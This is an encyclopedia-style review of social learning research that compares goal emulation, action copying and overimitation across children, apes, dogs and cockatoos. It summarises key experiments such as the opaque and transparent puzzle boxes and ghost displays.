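# Goal Emulation and Action Copying in Human and Animal Social Learning

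## What an observer can learn: places, results, goals and actions

Goal emulation and action copying are two ways of learning by watching another person or animal, called the demonstrator. A learner who copies actions does what the demonstrator did in much the same way. A learner who emulates a goal works out what the demonstrator was trying to achieve and finds a way to achieve it, which may involve quite different actions. Both are forms of social learning, which is any learning influenced by other individuals. In *Social learning in humans and other animals*, Gariépy, Watson and colleagues (2014) find it in octopuses, birds, rats, monkeys and chimpanzees as well as people. Research comparing goal emulation with action copying has concentrated on apes and young children, partly because children often copy steps that plainly do nothing.

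A woman sits down at a table, taps the lid of a jar twice with a spoon, twists the lid off and eats an olive. Seven people watching her might each respond differently, and psychologists have a name for each case. The first becomes livelier just from having company. The second grows interested in the table, or in jars. The third, who saw the woman's face as she ate, now likes olives. The fourth has learned that the lid turns. The fifth has noticed only that a closed jar became an open one, and prises the next lid off with a knife. The sixth thinks the woman wanted an olive, and might leave the jar alone and open a tin. The seventh picks up a spoon, taps the lid twice, twists it off and eats an olive.

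### Kinds of social learning

A demonstrator can influence an observer just by being present. This effect, called social facilitation, makes the observer readier to act but gives it no information about the task. In Robert Zajonc's 1965 definition, a passive companion "energizes all responses made salient by the stimulus" in front of the observer (quoted in Heyes, 2000). If an observer works faster beside a companion that does nothing, social facilitation is enough to explain it.

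Local and stimulus enhancement work through attention. In local enhancement, activity at a place attracts the observer to that place. In stimulus enhancement, activity with an object makes the observer more interested in objects of that kind, wherever they are. Either way, the observer learns the rest alone, so it would go straight to the jar but still have to work out how to open the lid. *The evolution of social learning mechanisms and cultural phenomena in group foragers* simulates both processes in foraging animals. Local enhancement needs no rule of its own in the simulation, because animals that stay with the group end up feeding where the group feeds. Stimulus enhancement does have a rule. After a forager sees a neighbour eat a type of food, it is more likely to eat that food for the next thirty minutes, with no direct effect on its skill or the reward it expects.

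Heyes remarked that stimulus enhancement had been a recognised category for some sixty years without a clear demonstration, because the known cases could equally have been social facilitation or local enhancement. In *Stimulus Enhancement*, Heyes, Ray and colleagues let rats watch another rat press one of two levers a hundred times for food, then gave the observers both levers and rewarded them for pressing either. The observers preferred the lever they had seen used. Rats that had the same company but were behind a metal screen that blocked their view showed no such preference. A second experiment tested the observers in a different chamber, so that the place itself could not explain the result. They still did better at first if the rewarded lever was the one they had seen pressed.

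Observational conditioning changes how the observer feels about an object. Gariépy and colleagues report that sheep, cats, mice, monkeys and humans come to fear something after seeing another individual's reaction to it, and that infant macaques eat less of a food to which their mother has developed an aversion. The observer learns to like or dislike the object but doesn't learn a technique, so the evidence for this kind of learning is whether the observer approaches or avoids the object when it later meets it alone.

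An affordance is something an object lets one do, such as unscrewing a lid or raking with a stick. In affordance learning, the observer learns what objects allow by watching what happens to them. Huang and Charman (2005), in *Gradations of emulation learning in infants' imitation of actions on objects*, use the term to cover both the properties of moving objects and their relations of cause and effect. This knowledge is useful beyond the original task, so researchers can test for it by looking for transfer to new tasks. Someone who has learned from the olive jar that lids unscrew should have less trouble with a thermos flask.

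Object movement re-enactment is narrower. The observer makes the objects move as they did in the demonstration, using any body movements that work. A child who saw the woman turn the lid anticlockwise, and then turns it anticlockwise between her knees, is copying the lid's movement without copying the woman's. Experimenters can test for this with a ghost display, in which the objects move without anyone acting on them.

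In end-state emulation, the observer reproduces the result without copying the path to it or considering what the demonstrator wanted. Goffin cockatoos are a good example. The species is not known to use tools, but a captive bird named Figaro had invented a way of raking in nuts with a stick. In *Social transmission of tool use and tool manufacture in Goffin cockatoos*, Auersperg, von Bayern and colleagues (2014) let six other birds watch him, while six more saw hidden magnets move the stick or the nut. All three males that watched Figaro were getting the nut by their fifth session, but the three females in that group and the birds in the magnet group never did. Figaro put the stick through the wire front at various heights and kept adjusting its tip as the nut moved. The three males kept the stick on the floor and flicked the nut out sideways, and one of them had his own method of sliding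 the stick in with his tongue.

The successful birds got the same result by a different technique, as end-state emulation predicts, and Auersperg and colleagues favour that explanation. But the apparatus may also have helped. Its floor was smoother and its gaps at ground level were wider than in the setting where Figaro first worked out his method, so flicking was easy to discover by chance. Copying results alone also does not easily explain why the magnet group failed, because those birds saw similar movements of stick and nut. Something about seeing another bird handle the tool mattered, but with six birds in each group it is hard to say what.

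In goal emulation, the observer attributes a goal to the demonstrator and devises their own strategy to reach it. When a demonstration succeeds, the result and the goal are usually the same, so the observer's behaviour cannot show which one they had in mind. The two differ when a demonstration fails. If the woman strains at the lid and gives up, an observer who has grasped her goal may open the jar anyway, even though they never saw an open jar. Results and goals also differ when an action is accidental. Carpenter and Call, in *Comparing the imitative skills of children and nonhuman apes*, describe an experiment in which an adult performed pairs of similar-looking actions, saying "There!" after one and "Woops!" after the other. Infants of 14 to 18 months reproduced the intended actions more often than the accidental ones.

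Finally, an observer can imitate, which means copying the form of the demonstrator's actions. The standard way to detect imitation is a two-action test, in which demonstrators reach the same result by different movements and researchers check whether each observer uses the movement it saw. Keas, which are large New Zealand parrots, did not pass such a test with a box closed by stoppers. In *Two-action task, testing imitative social learning in kea (Nestor notabilis)*, birds that had watched a trained demonstrator were quicker than birds that had not, but they did not match the demonstrator's action or the colour of the stopper. Occasionally, researchers can recognise imitation without a test. *The pervasive role of social learning in primate lifetime development* describes a young chimpanzee that went through the motions of nut cracking while watching an older one do it. The youngster had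 no hammer or nut, so it was copying the movements and could not have been trying to reproduce the result.

Researchers disagree about how much understanding imitation requires. Huang and Charman explain that one camp reserves the word for copying that involves understanding the demonstrator's intention, and calls all other copying mimicry. The other camp follows the psychologist Cecilia Heyes, who requires only that the observer copy a new feature of the demonstrator's body movement. Researchers don't use either camp's terms consistently. Froese and Leavens (2014) observe in *The direct perception hypothesis* that newborns' imitation would arguably be mimicry under the stricter definition, yet researchers still call it imitation.

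### How the meaning of "emulation" changed

The child psychologist David Wood introduced the term "emulation" in 1988 (Huang and Charman give the date as 1989) to describe children who use their own methods to reach an end that someone has shown them. In 1990 the comparative psychologist Michael Tomasello used it to explain an odd result that his group had published three years earlier. Young chimpanzees had watched another chimpanzee use a T-shaped tool, in two steps, to get food that was out of reach. Carpenter and Call recount that these chimpanzees learned to use the tool, unlike those that saw no demonstration, but did not learn the two-step method. Tomasello proposed that an emulator focuses on the effects of the demonstrator's strategy on the environment rather than on the strategy itself.

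That proposal does not require a chimpanzee to consider what the other one wanted. Froese and Leavens point out that emulation, as first proposed, did not involve understanding goals, because the observed results alone could account for the behaviour. Wood and Tomasello both obscured this by writing of results and goals almost interchangeably. Whiten and Ham (1992), in *On the Nature and Evolution of Imitation in the Animal Kingdom*, then reappraised a century of research on how one animal comes to act like another, and put all emulation under the single label "goal emulation".

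In 2005, Huang and Charman divided emulation into four kinds: end-state emulation, goal emulation, object movement re-enactment and affordance learning. The first two depend on sensitivity to outcomes and the other two on sensitivity to how objects move. Only goal emulation involves attributing a goal to anyone.

In a 2025 computational paper, *No Evidence for Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Social Learning Strategies*, Levy, Roberts-Gaal and Cushman used "goal emulation" for a demanding process in which the learner infers the demonstrator's goals and beliefs from their actions and then plans with a causal model of the environment. They also write that non-human primates mainly use goal emulation, citing, among other studies, a 1993 experiment by Nagell and colleagues with a rake. Carpenter and Call cite the same experiment as evidence that chimpanzees copied the result and not the action,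 and conclude that apes appear to attend solely to results. Describing the chimpanzees' behaviour as goal emulation in the 2025 sense therefore implies that they inferred the demonstrator's goals and beliefs, for which the experiment gave no evidence.

Neuroscientists also use "emulation" in another sense. *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making*, a 2026 review, uses it to mean revising one's own estimate of an option after seeing what reward someone else got from it. "Imitation" has also come to be used more broadly. The participants in *The actions of others act as a pseudo-reward to drive imitation* learned which option a demonstrator had chosen but never saw a movement, so someone who studies animal behaviour would hesitate to call what they did imitation.

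### Objections to a two-way split

Given this history, some researchers doubt that sorting learners into imitators and emulators is useful. Carpenter and Call compare the usual terms to a chemistry that starts with molecules and has no atoms. They start instead with the kinds of information in a demonstration: actions, results, goals and, in a later revision, context. Using only the action is mimicry, using only the result is emulation, and using only the goal is goal emulation. Using all three is imitative learning. The scheme also covers combinations that the classic terms left out, such as using the action and result without understanding the goal. Context affects how an observer interprets the other elements. If the food at the end of a rake is rotten, for example, an observer may conclude that the demonstrator wants something else. Carpenter and Call add that learners shift their attention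 among these elements between tasks, and even between attempts at the same task, so a single label for a whole species leaves out much of this variation.

The usual definitions also draw a questionable line between body movements and object movements. They class copying the arc of someone's hammer as object movement re-enactment and copying the arc of their fist as imitation, though both may draw on much the same abilities. Andrew Whiten's group came to class object movement re-enactment, end-state emulation and goal emulation as forms of copying, and to distinguish imitation from emulation by how closely the observer's behaviour matches the demonstrator's. Huang and Charman knew of this change but still classed object movement re-enactment as emulation.

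One learner may also both emulate and imitate for a single reason. Rational imitation is copying an unusual action only when the demonstrator's circumstances do not explain it. An infant who leaves the action out because the adult had no choice but to do it that way looks like an emulator, but the same infant copies the action and looks like an imitator when the adult ignored an easier option. *What's Special about Human Imitation?* treats "rational imitation" and "goal emulation" as alternative names for this phenomenon. Froese and Leavens reach a similar position from the study of perception. In their view, people normally see what an action is for and overlook its physical details, much as one sees either the figure in a picture or its background. When the action makes no sense to observers, the details stand out and observers copy them closely.

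A deeper complaint is that the categories describe what an observer learns but not how the learning happens. An earlier paper by Heyes, *Social learning in animals*, matched some of them to kinds of learning that animals also do alone. It treated stimulus enhancement as learning about a single stimulus, and observational conditioning as learning that one stimulus goes with another. A 2019 model, *Social learning through associative processes*, extends the idea to a standard list of social learning terms. Ordinary associative learning, together with inborn tendencies and earlier experience, accounts for many of them, though some remain difficult for the model to explain. Several of the terms may therefore refer to the same mechanism in different settings.

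### Overimitation and causal opacity

The woman's two taps are worth copying if they help open the jar, perhaps by loosening the seal, but a watcher may not be able to tell whether they do. Causal opacity means that a learner cannot see which steps of a method produce its result, or how. Copying every step is then a sensible precaution. If the lid is already lying loose on the jar, the taps visibly accomplish nothing, and a watcher who copies them anyway is overimitating.

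In *'Over-imitation'*, a review of 54 studies, Hoehl, Keupp and colleagues define overimitation as copying actions that the learner can see are unnecessary for the goal of the sequence. Horner and Whiten (2005) started this line of research with the experiment in *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, which used an opaque and a transparent puzzle box. Only copying the useless steps on the transparent box meets the definition. Hoehl and colleagues argue that copying them on the opaque box is just learning what an unfamiliar object does. They also distinguish overimitation from copying clumsy methods that do work, such as using a tool where a hand would be simpler, and use "faithful imitation" as the umbrella term for both behaviours. Other authors have drawn the boundaries less strictly, and some have scored useless steps and choice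 of tool together on one scale, so figures for "overimitation" from different studies may not measure the same thing.

Lyons, Young and Keil coined the term "overimitation" in 2007. Gardiner objected that it suggests children do more than they saw, when they actually copy very exactly, and proposed "indiscriminate imitation" instead. Whiten has used "blanket copying". Hoehl and colleagues concede that "overimitation" can mislead, but they keep it because scores of studies already use it. They deny it implies that children add to the demonstration or that copying this way is a fault in them. Children do sometimes add to what they saw, however. Froese and Leavens mention a three-year-old who watched a demonstrator twist a useless pin 16 times and then twisted it 161 times.

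The "imitation" in "overimitation" is also open to question. Studies of overimitation traditionally record whether a child performs the useless step and pay little attention to how the child performs it, according to *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature*. A child who saw the woman tap the lid with a spoon in her right hand, and who then knocks on it with her left fist, has repeated the step without copying the form of the action. Most scoring schemes would count her as an overimitator, although she may have copied only an effect on the lid. McGuigan and Whiten (2009) used a rival term, "overemulation", in the title of their study of tool use by two-year-olds, *Emulation and "overemulation" in the social learning*.

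### Policies, utilities and causal models

Researchers who write mathematical models of social learning describe the same possibilities using three terms. A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each situation: if the lid is on, tap it twice; if it has been tapped, twist it. Utility is the value an agent gets from an outcome minus the time, effort or other losses involved in reaching it, so an olive is worth less if it takes ten minutes to extract. Keßler, Bautista-Salinero and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference*, use a simple version of utility in which simulated agents search a grid for rewards and lose one point for every move that finds no reward. An agent that collects 50 points on its tenth move has a utility of 41. A causal model is knowledge of what each action leads to, in this case that twisting frees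 the lid and tapping does not. Copying a policy takes little computation because it requires no causal model, but as Levy and colleagues note, a copied policy may work only in a narrow range of circumstances. A learner who knows what the demonstrator values and how the environment works can work out a new plan when the jar has a different lid.

### One behaviour, several possible causes

These distinctions are clear in theory but hard to apply to an animal or a child. The psychologist Lloyd Morgan had a dog that opened the garden gate so deftly that a visitor might have credited it with insight. Morgan knew otherwise because he had recorded the fumbling by which the dog gradually learned to do it. *Social Learning in Horses* retells the story alongside two famous traditions, potato washing in Japanese macaques and the opening of milk bottles by tits. Both look like imitation to anyone who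 sees only the final behaviour, but later researchers have doubted that either is.

Controlled experiments have the same difficulty. Whiten and colleagues showed apes how to open an "artificial fruit", a box with locking devices, and reported that chimpanzees and gorillas copied some of the demonstrator's actions, such as twisting or pulling a device. According to Carpenter and Call, Tomasello replied that the apes might have learned only a fact about the box, that the device could twist. The keas that worked faster after a demonstration could have been responding to the presence of another bird or to the place where they had seen it working. Even a learner's internal state can be misleading evidence of what it learned. Keßler and colleagues built simulated learners that never infer a goal and only follow an expert around or place extra value on its moves. In three of the four versions, these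 learners' value estimates ended up closer to the expert's than did those of learners that had worked alone.

To identify the process, an experimenter has to arrange a situation in which the candidate processes lead to different behaviour. With the jar, the experimenter could loosen the lid in plain view before the woman taps it, or give the watcher a jar whose lid snaps off instead of turning. A watcher who understood that she wanted an olive will pull the new lid up, while one who learned only her movements will still try to twist it.

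## Experiments comparing apes and children on the same task

### Rakes and artificial fruits

Nagell, Olguin and Tomasello (1993), in *Processes of social learning in the tool use of chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*, gave chimpanzees and two-year-old children a rake-like tool and an object that was out of reach. In this two-action test, a person showed some learners one way to use the tool and showed others a different way. The children used whichever method they had seen. The chimpanzees did better than chimpanzees that had seen no demonstration, so they had learned something by watching, but they behaved the same whichever method they had seen. Nagell and colleagues concluded that the chimpanzees had attended to what the tool could do and the result of using it, while the children had attended to the demonstrator's method.

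Whiten's artificial fruit, the box with locking devices, was also a two-action test, but chimpanzees copied some of what they had seen in it. Horner and Whiten suggested that the results conflict because the effect of a rake is easier to see than the effect of pulling out a bolt. A chimpanzee can watch the rake act on the food the whole time, so it can work out its own way of raking. A chimpanzee that doesn't know what a bolt does has more reason to copy. If they are right, chimpanzees should copy more when the same task is made harder to see into and emulate more when it is made easier.

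### The opaque box and the transparent box

Horner and Whiten built two boxes that differed only in whether the walls were opaque or transparent. Each had a hole in the top, behind a bolt, and another in the front, behind a small door. The front hole opened into a tube with the reward at the bottom. A barrier inside the box kept any tool put through the top hole from reaching the tube. A human demonstrator tapped the bolt with a metal rod, removed the bolt and pushed the rod into the top hole, where it struck the barrier. Then the demonstrator opened the door, put the rod into the front hole and drew out the reward. With the transparent box, observers could see that the rod never touched the tube when it went in through the top. The tube was opaque in both boxes, so learners could not see the reward and aim for it.

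The participants were 12 chimpanzees aged two to six at a sanctuary in Uganda and 16 children aged three and four from nurseries in Scotland. Each learner was tested with both boxes, and half of each species began with the opaque one. With each box, the learner watched three demonstrations before the first attempt and one more before each of the next two. Horner and Whiten calculated what share of each learner's rod insertions went into the useless top hole and reported the medians.

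| Learners | Opaque box | Transparent box |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees that began with the opaque box | 59% | 6% |
| Chimpanzees that began with the transparent box | 8% | 0% |
| Children who began with the opaque box | 71% | 80% |
| Children who began with the transparent box | 80% | 75% |

The chimpanzees that started with the opaque box often put the rod into the top hole, but nearly stopped once they could see inside. Those that started with the transparent box mostly ignored the top hole and continued to ignore it when the box was opaque, presumably because they already knew it led nowhere. The difference appeared on the first attempt, before they could have learned by trial and error. The children's behaviour did not change significantly between the two boxes, whichever came first.

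Two further tests checked whether the chimpanzees knew enough to see why the top hole was useless. In one, they chose between two rakes, only one of which would touch the food when pulled, and the median chimpanzee chose correctly 80% of the time. In the other, a clear panel blocked the food in one of two places, and the median score was 75%. Guessing would have given 50% in both tests.

The bolt could be pushed or dragged out and the door could be lifted or slid, so Horner and Whiten could also look for closer copying. Chimpanzees that had seen the demonstrator lift the door lifted it in a median of 96% of their door openings, against 33% for those that had seen it slid. They did not copy how the demonstrator removed the bolt. Most of them found that the rod would fit through a small gap behind it, and the five that did remove it did not reliably use the method they had seen. The children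 copied the demonstrator's method for both the door and the bolt. Those who had seen the bolt pushed out used that method a median of 100% of the time, against 0% for those who had seen it dragged out.

In a pilot study, children told the experimenter they thought the game was about copying, so in the main experiment she told each child to do whatever they thought necessary to get the sticker, and left the room. The children still copied, and typically put the bolt and door back before calling her in. Horner and Whiten suspected that children saw the useless steps as deliberate, and they contrasted this result with an experiment by Want and Harris, in which three-year-olds saw a mistake once, heard the demonstrator say "Oops", and left the mistake out.

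The evidence that chimpanzees imitate when they can't see inside the box is weaker than the evidence that they stop imitating when they can. The evidence for imitation comes mainly from six animals, and every chimpanzee in the experiment saw a demonstration, so there is no record of how often one would poke a rod into the top hole without seeing it done. Clay and Tennie, in *Is over-imitation a uniquely human phenomenon?*, add that these chimpanzees already knew how to use sticks. They could have learned only where to put the stick, which is local enhancement. Lifting or sliding a door moves the door as well as the hand, so the chimpanzees may have copied the door's movement, which is object movement re-enactment. The same objections apply to the children.

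### Separating actions from results

Call, Carpenter and Tomasello (2005), in *Copying results and copying actions in the process of social learning*, separated a demonstrator's actions from their result. The task was to open a tube, either by breaking it in the middle or by pulling the caps off its ends. Some chimpanzees and children saw only the actions, which stopped short of opening the tube. Others saw only a tube that was already open. A third group saw the whole demonstration, and a fourth saw neither part. The researchers recorded whether each learner opened the tube, opened it in the same place as the demonstrator, and copied the demonstrator's actions or style.

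Chimpanzees mainly reproduced the results, while children often reproduced the actions, which agrees with the rake study. Here, though, the chimpanzees watched another chimpanzee and the children watched another person, so the rake study's use of a human demonstrator can't be the whole reason for the difference between the species.

### Useless actions in bonobos and orangutans

Clay and Tennie wanted a test that a learner could not pass by copying what the objects did or where the tool went, so they used hand movements that had no physical effect. A person held a small wooden box, made two gestures, then opened the box and handed over the reward inside. In one version, the demonstrator rubbed the top of the box with the back of the hand, then rotated a wrist in the air beside it. In the other, the demonstrator traced a cross on the lid with a finger, then ran the finger around the groove.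 Bonobos were unlikely to make the rubbing and wrist-turning movements ordinarily, but Clay had seen bonobos at the sanctuary make the tracing movements. After three demonstrations, the learner got an identical-looking box that did not open and had up to two minutes with it.

Of the 53 children who saw the gestures, 42 copied at least one before trying to pull the box apart, and 15 of those copied both. None of the 19 children in a control group, who saw the box opened without gestures, made any of the gestures. None of the 46 bonobos, from a sanctuary near Kinshasa, copied a gesture. They pounded, bit, kicked and shook the box, and ten gave it back to the experimenter as if asking for help.

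The study tested 46 bonobos aged 3 to 29, so a few uncooperative animals are unlikely to explain the result. But the gestures were both useless and purely bodily, so a bonobo might leave them out because it saw no point in them or because it could not copy them. Clay and Tennie accept that the bonobos may have been unable, unwilling or both. Their evidence for inability comes from two earlier studies of chimpanzees, in which the only information available was the demonstrated action. No chimpanzee copied an unfamiliar action, although one copied a familiar one.

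Researchers have tested orangutans less. Clay and Tennie cite a 2010 study by Nielsen and Susianto that found no overimitation in captive orangutans. Horner and Whiten describe an older experiment in which orangutans watched both people and other orangutans work a lever on an opaque box. The orangutans failed to get the food, which they could get only by copying. Horner and Whiten thought the lever movements might have been too small or too alike for the animals to tell apart. A 2023 review, *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature*, criticizes several claims about human uniqueness but accepts that there was still no evidence that apes copy actions they can see are irrelevant.

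### Positive results in dogs

Some dogs repeat useless actions, but this may not be overimitation. In *Exploring the evolutionary origins of overimitation*, Johnston, Holden and Santos (2017) showed dogs and dingoes a puzzle box with a lid that had to be opened and a lever that did nothing. On the first trial, 75% of the dogs and 54% of the dingoes performed both actions, but both species used the lever less as the trials went on. After two further experiments, Johnston and colleagues concluded that the animals were exploring the box for themselves, not overimitating.

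Huber, Popovová and colleagues (2018), in *Would dogs copy irrelevant actions from their human caregiver?*, found this reading surprising because many dogs had used the lever at first and about half still did on the fourth trial. They also doubted that a dog could tell by looking that a lever attached to the box had no effect on the lid, so they moved the useless action away from the food. The dog's owner went to a wall, got down on hands and knees, and touched a blue dot and then a yellow dot with their nose. The owner then walked to a sliding door 130 centimetres from the dots, knelt again and nosed it open to reveal a piece of sausage. Some dogs saw the two actions in the opposite order or saw only one.

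Of the 45 dogs that saw the dots touched, 22 touched at least one, compared with two of the 15 that had seen only the door. Few dogs copied more closely. Eleven touched both dots, three of them in the right order, and only two reproduced the entire sequence. Huber and colleagues acknowledge that local and stimulus enhancement are enough to explain the result for most of the dogs, since seeing the owner at the dots would have made the dogs interested in them.

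They also propose that the dogs treated the demonstration as a social game or as something they were supposed to do. Dogs with more training were more likely to touch both dots. *Watched or not*, a 2024 study of dogs' overimitation, reports that later work from the same laboratory supports these explanations. In that work, dogs copied their caregiver more than a stranger, and often did the useless action after they had already eaten the food.

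Mackie and Huber (2024), in *Dogs with prior experience of a task still overimitate their caregiver*, tested whether dogs that overimitate are simply confused about what gets them the reward. In their task, the owner stepped into an open box, pushed the lid off a bucket to show a ball, and stepped into the box again. Of the 81 dogs, one group tried out the box and bucket before seeing the demonstrations, another saw only the demonstrations, and a control group had neither. Prior experience did not reduce interest in the box. Both groups that saw demonstrations at least approached it on about 38% of opportunities, compared with 21% for the control group. However, experienced dogs tended to fetch the ball before going to the box, while inexperienced dogs went to the box first.

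A dog that visits the box with the ball already in its mouth can't be trying to get the ball, so Mackie and Huber attribute these later visits to a social motive. They attribute the earlier visits of inexperienced dogs partly to confusion. But they scored generously, giving a dog a point just for walking up to the box while looking at it. The owner had stepped into the box. Experienced dogs put all four paws in it nine times in 100 trials, inexperienced dogs seven times in 112 trials, and dogs that had seen no demonstration five times in 112 trials. The demonstrations clearly drew dogs to the box, but there is little evidence that they taught dogs to step into it.

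### Do apes emulate and children imitate?

Whiten, McGuigan and colleagues (2009), in *Emulation, imitation, over-imitation and the scope of culture for child and chimpanzee*, argue that the usual summary by the end of the 1990s, that apes emulate and children imitate, underestimates how much both species imitate. Children copy even steps that have no effect. Horner, Whiten and colleagues (2006) found in *Faithful replication of foraging techniques along cultural transmission chains* that chimpanzees pass on local ways of getting food. Many researchers had thought emulation too imprecise to sustain such traditions. Chimpanzees also did poorly with ghost displays, which show the object movements that an emulator is supposed to use, without anyone performing them. Whiten and colleagues conclude that chimpanzees rely on imitation more than researchers had recognised, and choose among several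 ways of learning, including emulation.

The results with opaque and transparent boxes support the point about choice, since the same chimpanzees behaved differently when they could see inside. The argument for imitation is less secure. Most of the tasks involve a door or lever that moves in one of two directions, and Clay and Tennie object that a chimpanzee can pass them by reproducing the object's movement. They add that even reptiles have passed such tests. They also interpret the ghost displays differently, citing a 2008 study, co-authored by Whiten, in which chimpanzees did reproduce such movements without seeing anyone make them.

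Better evidence that apes can copy body movements comes from "do as I do" experiments, in which a trainer teaches an ape to copy a set of actions on request and then demonstrates new ones. *The pervasive role of social learning in primate lifetime development* treats these experiments as direct evidence that apes imitate, though less exactly than children. *What's Special about Human Imitation?* describes two young chimpanzees that trained five days a week for several months, in two or three daily sessions of 30 to 40 minutes. Two independent judges then agreed that the chimpanzees had copied nearly half of the actions shown. An orangutan named Chantek, who had also had language training, scored between 67% and 100% on actions directed at his own body.

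Being raised by humans also seems to help apes copy actions. The same review describes a 1993 study in which Tomasello and colleagues compared human-reared chimpanzees and bonobos, others not reared by humans, and children aged 18 and 30 months. When the action was familiar, such as spinning an object or standing it up, the human-reared apes copied a fair number of demonstrations, while the other apes failed to copy most of them. The 30-month-olds were almost twice as accurate as the human-reared apes. The apes did better than the children at only two actions, brushing foam on the floor and wiping it with a squeegee, which may have been more familiar to the apes.

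Researchers disagree about what this improvement means. Tomasello and Heyes have each suggested that apes lack the social experience that children get, in which case the right upbringing should close the gap. The review argues that a gap remains, because human-reared apes still have trouble copying unfamiliar actions, new uses of tools and gestures that involve no object. It infers that humans evolved specialised abilities for copying these. Only a handful of apes have had such an upbringing, and their training varied, so they provide weak evidence for a claim about evolution. They do show that apes can learn to copy actions that untrained apes fail to copy.

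The old summary is therefore more accurate for children than for apes. Three- to five-year-olds readily copied actions, including gestures that moved nothing, in every comparison that tested them. Untrained apes reproduce results, and sometimes where a tool went or how a door moved, but almost never a new body movement. "Emulation" describes some of this behaviour, but enhancement would explain other parts just as well. None of it requires goal emulation, because an ape that wanted the food in these tasks could succeed without considering what the demonstrator wanted.

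### Differences other than species

In most of these experiments the demonstrator was human, so the children watched a member of their own species while the apes watched a member of another. Call and colleagues avoided this problem, and Clay and Tennie cite a review of 23 studies in which the use of human demonstrators did not seem to explain the species differences. But the demonstrator's relationship to the learner may still matter. Horner's chimpanzees often sat beside the experimenter or on her lap, much as an infant would with its mother, while most of Clay and Tennie's bonobos handled the box inside a barred room.

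The apes had also grown up in unusual conditions. Most of the sanctuary animals had been orphaned by the trade in bush meat or pets. They had food, company and access to forest, but they had missed the years a wild ape spends with its mother. Horner and Whiten argue that their chimpanzees' mixed surroundings provided much of the stimulation of life in the wild, and that people had not trained them to use objects. But the children in the comparison had families and nursery teachers who showed them how to do things every day.

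Familiarity with the apparatus can change the result even when the learner's general tendencies stay the same. Chimpanzees that had already used the transparent box ignored the top hole of the opaque one, so a researcher who tested them only at that point would have seen no sign of copying. Children with the same experience kept using the top hole. A transparent wall helps only animals that understand what they see through it. The chimpanzees passed separate tests of this understanding, but researchers can't assume that dogs would.

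The apes worked for food and the children for stickers, and Clay and Tennie tested most of their bonobos before the morning feed to keep them motivated. A useless step delays the reward, which may matter more to a hungry animal than to a child waiting for a sticker. The timing of the reward may also matter, since many of the dogs turned to the useless action only after getting theirs. Horner and Whiten ended each trial as soon as the chimpanzee got the food, and Clay and Tennie's bonobos had a box that never opened, so neither experiment could have detected an ape that copied the useless steps after getting what it wanted.

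## Demonstrations with the actor removed or the action unfinished

A complete demonstration shows the action, the result and often the goal. Researchers can test which of these a learner uses by leaving part of the demonstration out. A ghost display leaves out the demonstrator, so a watcher would see the lid of the olive jar turn but would see no technique and no one with a goal. A failed attempt leaves out the result. Some researchers also show only the end state, such as a jar that is already open.

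In a ghost display, the object moves without a visible actor. Learners who do as well after this as after a full demonstration did not need to see the demonstrator's movements, and those who complete an action after watching a failed attempt did not need to see the result. Poor performance after a ghost display is harder to interpret, because removing the actor also removes the company, interest and apparent purpose that an actor provides.

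### Ghost displays for apes and children

Ghost displays are awkward to build, and people sometimes remain visible. For a nut-cracking display in *Testing the individual and social learning abilities of task-naïve captive chimpanzees*, researchers hung a hammer above a nut on clear fishing line. A keeper steadied the hammer before dropping it, and another person stood beside the anvil.

*Push or pull* (Tennie, Call and Tomasello, 2006) used a simpler apparatus, a box with a door that opened in either direction. Some learners saw a demonstrator push or pull the door, and others saw it move by itself. The demonstrator's actions influenced 18-month-old children, while both the actions and the door's own movements influenced 24-month-olds. Neither display affected how apes from all four great ape species opened the door. But most of the apes opened it without any demonstration, so they had little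 reason to pay attention to one.

Lydia Hopper and her colleagues gave chimpanzees a device that released food when part of it was lifted or poked. According to *Macaque monkeys learn by observation in the ghost display condition*, the chimpanzees learned to use it only if they had watched another chimpanzee that already knew how. But in her thesis, *Dissection of observational learning among chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children (Homo sapiens)*, Hopper (2008) reports that a second device, the Slide-box, provided the first evidence from a ghost display that chimpanzees emulate. Children who saw the Slide-box move by itself also appeared to emulate.

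According to Tennie, Call and Tomasello (2010), in *Evidence for Emulation in Chimpanzees in Social Settings*, the chimpanzees matched the Slide-box display only when another chimpanzee had been in the room with them, and only on their first trial. This need not mean that they forgot the display, because if a device gives food whichever way it moves, a learner that tries the other way has no reason to go back. The task also required little learning, since the chimpanzees only had to choose a direction. Hopper, Lambeth and colleagues note in *The importance of witnessed agency in chimpanzee social learning of tool use* that some studies suggest chimpanzees learn from ghost displays only when the task is relatively simple.

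### The cockatoos' two ghost controls

The Goffin cockatoos that saw magnets move the stick or the nut never learned to use the stick, while three of the six that watched Figaro use it did. Each bird in the magnet group saw both displays. Before each of its first five test sessions, a stick raked the nut out of the box while Figaro was absent. Before each of the next five, there was no stick, and the nut slid on a small metal dish to Figaro, who ate it. These birds therefore had ten sessions in which to succeed, while those that watched Figaro use the tool had five.

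Auersperg and colleagues used these displays to rule out explanations. If birds needed only to see how sticks and nuts move, they should have learned from the first display. Their failure to do so counts against affordance learning and object movement re-enactment. If they needed only to see the end state, Figaro with a nut, they should have learned from the second. The remaining explanation was what Auersperg and colleagues call result emulation, in which the observer reproduces what the demonstrator achieved without necessarily attributing a goal to it. They suggest that seeing Figaro cause the result made the observers more motivated and persistent, so that they discovered a technique for themselves. The birds that watched him did pick up the sticks more often than the magnet group.

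However, no bird saw the stick move by itself while Figaro was present. The observers might have learned just from seeing the stick move with another bird there, even if they never understood that Figaro was moving it. This is a serious possibility because in Hopper's Slide-box experiment, the ghost display worked only when another chimpanzee was present.

The birds could work out a good deal alone. Auersperg and colleagues later gave two of the successful males a block of wood instead of ready-made sticks. One began cutting his own tools in his fourth session without having seen another bird make one, and the other did so after a single session of demonstrations.

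### What failure after a ghost display can show

Whiten and colleagues took chimpanzees' poor results with ghost displays as a sign that chimpanzees rely on imitation. That inference holds only if the chimpanzees failed because they couldn't see an actor's movements, and they may have failed for other reasons. Howard, Wagner and colleagues (2017), in *Social Models Enhance Apes' Memory for Novel Events*, point out that a ghost display gives the observer less to look at, and that objects moving by themselves seem to defy the laws of physics. A bored or confused ape might learn nothing even if it were good at learning from results.

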